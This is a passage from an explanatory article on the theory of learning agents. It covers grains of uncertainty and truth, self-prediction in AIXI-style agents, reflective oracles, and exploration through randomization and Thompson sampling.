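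But the paper also describes the beliefs that agents approach after unlimited learning, and these can include probabilities of zero. If both players always cooperate, the probability of defecting shrinks toward zero. The paper defines what would follow from defecting by taking the limit of a sequence of models that all have a grain of uncertainty, the same method used with trembles in game theory.

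The answer again depends on the sequence. In one sequence, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. If the agent defects, the other player always defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and the agent prefers to cooperate. In another sequence, both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and the agent defects alone with probability ε, so defecting is worth 3. As ε shrinks, both sequences approach certainty that both players will cooperate.

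For one of its definitions of equilibrium, the paper makes the choice explicit by mixing the true distribution with a second one, q:

(1 − ε) × truth + ε × q.

In the limit, the agent uses the true distribution after any history and action that can occur, and q after all others. The two probability functions form a ranked list. The second, q, describes how the players' policies are related, for instance because a designer made them copies. The agents' actual behaviour does not determine q, so someone has to supply it.

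If agents can choose these beliefs freely and do not know their reward functions, almost any behaviour can persist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent's policy is optimal and no observation contradicts what it believes. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic, and the agent that stayed at home is a mild case of this.

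### Giving the truth positive weight

A different condition prevents the agent's *actual* behaviour from being a null event. Let T be the true universe, which includes the agent's own policy. A mixture has a *grain of truth* if it gives T a positive weight w(T). Since the mixture also includes all the other universes, every history h satisfies

P(h) ≥ w(T) × T(h).

If the agent gives the true hypothesis T a positive prior weight w(T), it also assigns positive probability to every history that has positive probability under T. If w(T) is 0.001, the agent can underestimate the probability of its actual history by at most a factor of 1,000. Its predictions also converge to the true ones with probability one, and its total expected prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most −log w(T), or about 6.9 in this case.

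To predict an ordinary environment, an agent usually needs only a broad enough set of hypotheses. But its own policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior to include that policy can change the policy.

Catt and colleagues describe how to add a mixture of environments to its own set of hypotheses by giving it some weight and reducing the other weights in proportion. This doesn't change the mixture, because averaging something with itself leaves it the same. They suggest that similar reasoning applies to policies, but Self-AIXI's policy differs from its mixture of policies, so adding it changes the self-model. That may change the best action, and the agent may then no longer follow the policy that was added.

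With several agents, each agent's policy also depends on how it predicts the others. This makes it hard to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who raised it for repeated games in 1993. Many impossibility results followed, and for a long time only small classes were known to have this property.

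Computability is another obstacle. An agent that plans optimally over all computable universes, such as Joint AIXI, can't itself be computable, so the universe it lives in isn't among its hypotheses. Adding more powerful machines to the hypothesis class makes the optimal agent more powerful too, so it may again fall outside the class.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way out in 2015. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer may be unable to answer. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that can use that same oracle. A machine can ask it, "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (If M might run forever without an output, the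 oracle may treat the missing probability as belonging to either output.)

The oracle must be able to randomize because some machines resemble the sentence G, "my probability for G is less than 1/2". Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which is the threshold where the oracle may answer at random.

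The same idea would remove the difficulty in Hoang's two-box example. Suppose that when Emma gives both boxes probability 1/2, Omega tosses a fair coin to decide where to put the reward. Each box then has an expected reward of 1/2, and neither choice is bad.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists. If the hypotheses are all machines with access to this oracle, another such machine can compute the agent's mixture and carry out its optimal policy. The agent is therefore one of its own hypotheses and can give itself positive weight. Wyeth and colleagues use this to construct a class that contains all computable strategies and an optimal strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. They also construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, a problem Catt and colleagues had left open. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*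 extends the method to agents that use one mixture for themselves and their world.

A computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but it can't determine how close it is at any given time. The construction therefore proves that consistent self-prediction is possible but doesn't provide a practical way to do it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proposes a different oracle, which answers questions about the agent's mixture directly and ignores machines that never produce an output. But all agents that use this oracle must share a prior and can only approximate optimal planning.

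### Learning about actions one does not take

A grain of truth does not solve the market problem. The agent that stays at home can give weight 1 to a universe in which it always stays and always gets 5. This universe correctly predicts everything that will happen to the agent, but it does not define an expected payoff for going. The oracle's random answers don't help either, because they occur only at exact thresholds, and the agent does not regard the choice as a tie.

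With a grain of uncertainty, the agent assigns positive probability to going, but its estimate of the payoff from going may still be inaccurate. Suppose the only universe in its beliefs where it goes is a completely random one, in which the payoff is equally likely to be 0, 1, 5 or 10. The agent then expects a payoff of 4 if it goes, so it stays and never finds out that the market pays 10.

Treating the action as an intervention can give it a value without assigning it any probability, but only if each universe specifies what would happen if the agent took the action. A probability distribution over histories does not specify this for histories with probability zero. AIXI's environments do, because they take actions as inputs. But an agent whose hypotheses are such environments can remain convinced that the market pays 2 if it never goes there and receives no other evidence.

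If the agent uses a random device to go to the market in some rounds, say 1% of them, then going has positive probability in the true universe. If the agent's prior gives positive weight to this universe, its predictions about the market will also converge to the truth.

However, randomizing can change what an action is evidence of. Suppose two copies intend to cooperate, but each has a separate random device that makes it defect 1% of the time. If one defects, that is evidence only about its own device, and the other still cooperates with probability 0.99. Defecting is then worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, compared with 1.98 for cooperating, so the copies no longer have a reason to cooperate. If they shared one device, they would always defect together, and defecting would be worth only 1.

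Random exploration can also be dangerous when the agent's fears are justified. Catt and colleagues point out that agents that meet some of the strictest standards of long-run optimality are certain to die eventually. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to the weights it currently assigns, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The agent then explores possibilities in proportion to how plausible it finds them, but adapting the method to agents that treat their own actions as evidence remains future work.
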